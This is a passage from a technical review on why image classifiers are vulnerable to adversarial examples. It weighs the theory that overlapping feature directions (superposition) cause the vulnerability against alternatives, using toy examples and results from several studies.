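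Gao and colleagues summarize the existing theorems. One shows that a trained two-layer ReLU network can be fragile on data that another network classifies robustly. Its proof analyses the stationary points of gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theorem requires the inner products between data points to be small, which limits the number of points. An extension to mixtures of Gaussian clusters requires nearly perpendicular centres, and a related result requires data from a low-dimensional manifold. Photographs don't obviously meet the condition on inner products, since pixel values are never negative and two bright images always overlap.

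The example also shows that fragile data and a faulty network are hard to separate as causes. By the 2019 definition, (p − q)·x is a useful, non-robust feature if the budget exceeds R/√k. The thresholded units are robust features of the same data for budgets below R/2. The data contain both kinds of feature, and the training method determines which the network learns.

### Amplification at a particular input

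These accounts explain which patterns a network learns to use, but not how strongly it amplifies them at a given image. The 2019 definition treats a feature as a given function f and lets the attacker choose a new δ for each x. It therefore covers both features that one direction reverses on every image and features that need a different direction for each image. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the directions of the gradients, or the singular vectors of the Jacobian J(x), across many images.

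In the cluster example, the fragile network has the same most damaging direction, q − p, at every positive centre. One perturbation therefore works on all of them, and deleting the ReLUs would not change that direction. In the robust network, the gradient at each positive centre is that cluster's own μⱼ, which is perpendicular to the gradients at the other positive centres. Johnson and Rim's conjecture places the instability in the part of the map that varies with the input, so it would suggest that the network with the varying gradient is the fragile one. But a gradient that changes with the input can be a sign that the network has kept its features separate.

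## Features that share directions in the network's representation

The robust network in the cluster example has a separate direction for every cluster, all perpendicular to one another, but a layer with d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout, that the network represents by a direction in the space of one layer's values. If a layer represents more than d features, some of their directions have to overlap, and this kind of representation is called superposition. Several researchers have proposed that attackers exploit the overlaps.

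### Reading one feature among many

Write aᵢ for the value of feature i and vᵢ for its direction, a vector of length 1. The layer then holds the sum h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …. A later layer can read feature j by taking the inner product of h with vⱼ, which gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is the feature's own value. The sum, called interference, adds the values of all the other features, each weighted by its overlap with feature j. If most features are zero on most inputs, few terms contribute at once, and a ReLU can remove much of the remaining interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout comes close to recovering both perfectly, while any linear readout misses at least half the variance of each.

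Three features in a plane can have directions 120° apart: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of these directions have an overlap of −0.5, so the reading of feature 1 is a₁ − a₂/2 − a₃/2, and the other two readings follow the same pattern.

| Feature values | Readings without a ReLU | Readings with a ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
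| (1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.9, −0.45, −0.45) | (0.9, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0.1, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | (0, 0.05, 0.05) |
| (0, −0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, −0.05, −0.05) | (0.1, 0, 0) |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes all the interference. Raising the other two features by 0.1 each then lowers the reading of feature 1 to 0.9, although feature 1 hasn't changed, and leaves their own readings at zero. If feature 1 is absent, the same increase doesn't affect its reading, because the ReLU blocks the negative interference.

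In the last row, an attacker has lowered features 2 and 3 by 0.1, and the network's output indicates feature 1, which is absent. No readout could avoid this mistake, because the three directions add up to zero, so h is (0.1, 0), the same as if feature 1 had the value 0.1 and the others were zero. If natural inputs never make a feature negative, it is sensible to infer that feature 1 is present.

Interference can be much larger when more features share the space. Suppose an attacker leaves one feature unchanged and changes the others by a total ℓ2 length of 1. With n features in d dimensions, the square of the largest possible change in the unchanged feature's reading, averaged over all choices of that feature, is at least n/d − 1. For three features in a plane this is 0.5, so a reading can move by about 0.71. For 100 features in 20 dimensions it is 4, so a typical reading can move by at least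 2. Changing each of the other 99 features by 0.01 can then move a reading by 0.2. Many small changes to features add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues described for pixels.

### The 2022 toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed a link between shared directions and adversarial examples after studying very small networks. Each number in the input x is one feature, which is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input to h = Wx and then tries to reproduce it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

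The network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were never zero, it represented the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

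Without the ReLU, the weights from the inputs to one output are a row of WᵀW. In a network without superposition, the first row is (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition, it looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap, and an attacker can use each of these entries to change the output. More data wouldn't remove the overlaps, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data.

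To test this, Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's ℓ2 length. Gradient attacks often failed on very sparse inputs, where the ReLUs were off 99% of the time, so they computed the best linear attack on each output and kept the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The calculation above suggests why. If the attacker can also change the feature itself, the average squared effect on a reading is at least n/d, the number of features per dimension.

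*Toy Models of Superposition* also reports a brief experiment with adversarial training. The training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took perturbations whose norm was 80% of the input's. The paper is cautious about how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition explains, and notes that other convincing theories don't rely on it.

### Changing superposition, then changing robustness

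In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. They trained 30 toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying the share of features active at once from 100% to 10%. The models with sparser features had more superposition and were more vulnerable, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. With the 2022 attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

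Making the features sparser changes the data as well as the superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should, if anything, make the sparse models look more robust, because fewer ReLUs are on. To avoid this problem, they next compared models trained at the same sparsity, with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. They also examined an ordinary model and a robust one in detail. The mean interference between different features was about twice as high in the ordinary model, and an adversarial input activated many interfering features in that model but few in the robust one.

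The robust models were often less vulnerable than their level of superposition would predict, so adversarial training must have changed something besides the number of features. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others, which might also explain the dip at opposite pairs.

Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. These learn a large set of directions and rebuild each output of a layer from a few of them. On ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders made smaller reconstruction errors on the more robust networks when the number of directions per input was the same (8, 16 or 32). Gorton and Lewis take a smaller error as a sign of less superposition and say they know of nothing else that could lower it.

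One possible explanation is that robust networks represent less about each image and so use fewer directions at a time. An autoencoder limited to 32 directions could perfectly reconstruct a layer's outputs if they all combined the same 32 perpendicular directions, but not if they combined 500, even though neither layer would have any superposition.

Attacks also activated more of the autoencoders' directions. In the last stage of ResNet-18, clean images activated 126 directions on average and PGD images 351, but images altered by a single gradient step activated only 128. Interference would produce the PGD increase, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also need more directions to describe unfamiliar ones.

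### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first version 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues designed a task in which the correct answer is known even after an attack. Each class has its own group of input numbers, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input x to a vector h = Wₑx, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, and scores each class c by the inner product w_c·h.

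The ℓ2 perturbation that best raises class t above class s points along

Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

In the trained networks, the inputs for each class entered h along roughly the same direction as that class's w. The attack therefore changes the inputs of a class c in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s). If the class directions were all perpendicular to each other, this change would be zero for every class except s and t.

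Stevinson and colleagues give a small example with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (1, 1)/√2, in which the best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the inputs of class 3. If w₃ is (1, −1)/√2 instead, the attack changes the inputs of classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −1, 1 and −√2, so half of its squared length is in the inputs of class 3, which is neither the source nor the target. Both networks have the same rank and the same two-dimensional space, so a theory based on rank alone can't distinguish them.

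PGD perturbations had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted direction. This agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and gradient attacks follow it in any linear network. Experiments that changed the overlaps are more informative. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the answer while leaving the correct class the same. With more classes per dimension, accuracy under attack fell:

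| Dimensions in the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes can't account for most of the fall in accuracy, although more classes could make the task harder to solve robustly even without any overlap. Accuracy is 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, but 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

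The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Features that are often active together tend to be represented in directions that limit how much they interfere with each other, so correlations in the data restrict how a network can arrange its features. The best attack depends only on the inner products between these directions, which don't change when all the directions are rotated together, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation are vulnerable to the same perturbations. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks 5% of the time with uncorrelated inputs, 33% with inputs correlated in pairs, and 98% when one pattern of correlation linked all the classes.

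### Tests on image classifiers

To see whether this carries over, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack from class s to class t, they measured how far it pushed every other class's score, to first order, and compared this with w_c·(w_t − w_s). The table gives the correlation for CIFAR-10, with accuracies under PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255:

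| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average size of overlap | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation also rose with tighter layers on CIFAR-100 and two other datasets, and in ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer networks. But the correlation partly follows from how the network computes its scores. The score of class c is w_c·h, so any attack that moves h along w_t − w_s changes each of the other scores in proportion to the overlap between w_c and that direction. When h has only two dimensions, it has few other directions to move in. The correlation shows which way attacks push h, but it doesn't show that the overlaps make h easy to push.

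The last two columns test the cause more directly, and they are evidence against overlap between the classes as the explanation. Going from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap to a fifth, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points. Ten dimensions are enough for each class to have its own direction, and the overlap of 0.12 is close to the 0.11 of ten directions spread as far apart as possible. The network with ten dimensions still lost about 85% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 80% for the network with two.

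Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue that the vulnerability isn't a general effect of low capacity. As the layer narrowed, accuracy on blurred or noisy images fell along with clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack was low at every width. This is a fair argument against the capacity explanation, but it doesn't show that superposition in this layer is responsible, although there may be more superposition in the layers before it.

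They also trained transformers without a narrow layer. With stronger weight decay, 95% of the variance fit in 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation, which measures how well the overlaps predict the attacks, rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The correlation does not measure how often the attacks succeed.

Image classifiers trained from different random weights had similar overlaps, with related classes such as cats and dogs close together, which could explain why attacks transfer between these networks too. But a transformer pretrained on millions of other images classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its arrangement of the classes varied randomly between training runs. If attacks still transfer between such networks, a shared arrangement of classes can't be the reason.

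### Could robust training reduce both by another route?

The toy experiments show that superposition can cause vulnerability, but they don't show that adversarial training works by reducing superposition. The training could instead change something else that reduces both superposition and vulnerability.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes such a cause. He repeated the toy experiment and found that adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones. He then made 30 of the 100 features strong, with values up to 6, and the other 70 faint, with values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of sparsity he tested, while the ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that robust training discards the non-robust features, and that superposition decreases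 because the model has fewer features to represent.

The faint features had little chance of surviving, since the attack budget was 10% of the average input's length, or roughly 1, which is five times the largest value a faint feature can have. A network would drop such a feature even if nothing interfered with it. Suppose a feature with value x has a dimension to itself, and the network reports g·x for some g between 0 and 1. An attacker who changes the feature by ε can make the error as large as

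(1 − g)x + gε = x + g(ε − x).

If ε is larger than x, the error is smallest when g = 0, so the network does best to ignore the feature. In a layer with more features than dimensions, ignoring it also removes its overlaps with other features, which reduces superposition as a side effect. Repeating the experiment with 100 dimensions for the 100 features would show how many of them adversarial training drops when there is no interference. The experiment also treats "non-robust" as "faint", which Elimadi describes as an approximation, and it uses a network that reproduces its input instead of classifying it.

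*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two quantities don't always move together. It also uses sparse autoencoders, but its count of features depends on how evenly the network uses them. If pᵢ is feature i's share of total activation, the effective number of features is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). Four features count as 4 if their shares are equal, but as about 1.2 if one has 97% and the others have 1% each. The measure of superposition is this effective number divided by the number of neurons.

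In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known answer. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training sometimes raised the measure while making networks more robust, when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare. On harder tasks, or in smaller networks, it lowered the measure. Bereska and colleagues say that the increase in more robust networks contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability.

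If the count is accurate, it contradicts the prediction that robust training always reduces superposition. But the count doesn't measure the overlaps between features, which determine how much they interfere. A network could represent more features and still arrange them so that the worst combinations cause less interference. Gorton and Lewis also found that the number of features per dimension wasn't enough to predict the robustness of their adversarially trained models. Shi and colleagues weigh both measures in their survey and conclude that nobody has established how common this mechanism is in deep networks, or whether vulnerability depends on it.

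A model can be vulnerable without superposition. The two-coordinate Gaussian classifier in the previous section has features that don't overlap, but it is still vulnerable because it puts a large weight on its faint coordinate. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples.

### Fixed overlaps, changing sensitivity

The weights determine the overlaps between the vᵢ, which are the same for every input, but the overlaps' effect on the output varies because the input determines which ReLUs are on. In the three-feature example, the fixed map is WᵀW, and the Jacobian with respect to the feature values is WᵀW with the row for each reading that is off set to zero.

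The fixed map stretches every perturbation whose three entries add up to zero by a factor of 1.5, so it doesn't single out one sensitive direction, but the activation pattern does. At (1, 0, 0), only the first row of the Jacobian is nonzero, and the most sensitive direction is (2, −1, −1), with a factor of 1.22. At (0, 0.1, 0.1), the second and third rows are nonzero, and the most sensitive direction is (0, 1, −1), with a factor of 1.5. These two directions are perpendicular, even though the features overlap in the same way at both inputs.

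In an image classifier, the features are nonlinear functions of the pixels. To raise class t above class s, an attacker wants to move the last hidden layer's activations along w_t − w_s, which is the same for every image. The most effective pixel changes lie along Jₕ(x)ᵀ(w_t − w_s), where Jₕ(x) is the Jacobian of that layer with respect to the pixels. In the linear network of Stevinson and colleagues, Jₕ is always Wₑ, so the same perturbation is best for every input with the same source and target class. In a vision transformer, Jₕ(x) changes from image to image, so the best perturbation can change too.

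The transformer with ten dimensions for its ten classes had little overlap in its last layer but was still easy to attack, so most of its sensitivity probably comes from Jₕ(x). Interference in earlier layers could be the cause, but so could large weights on faint patterns or anything else that makes those layers sensitive to small changes in their input. Distinguishing these explanations would require identifying the features in the earlier layers, changing their overlaps without changing which features the network uses, and attacking the network again.
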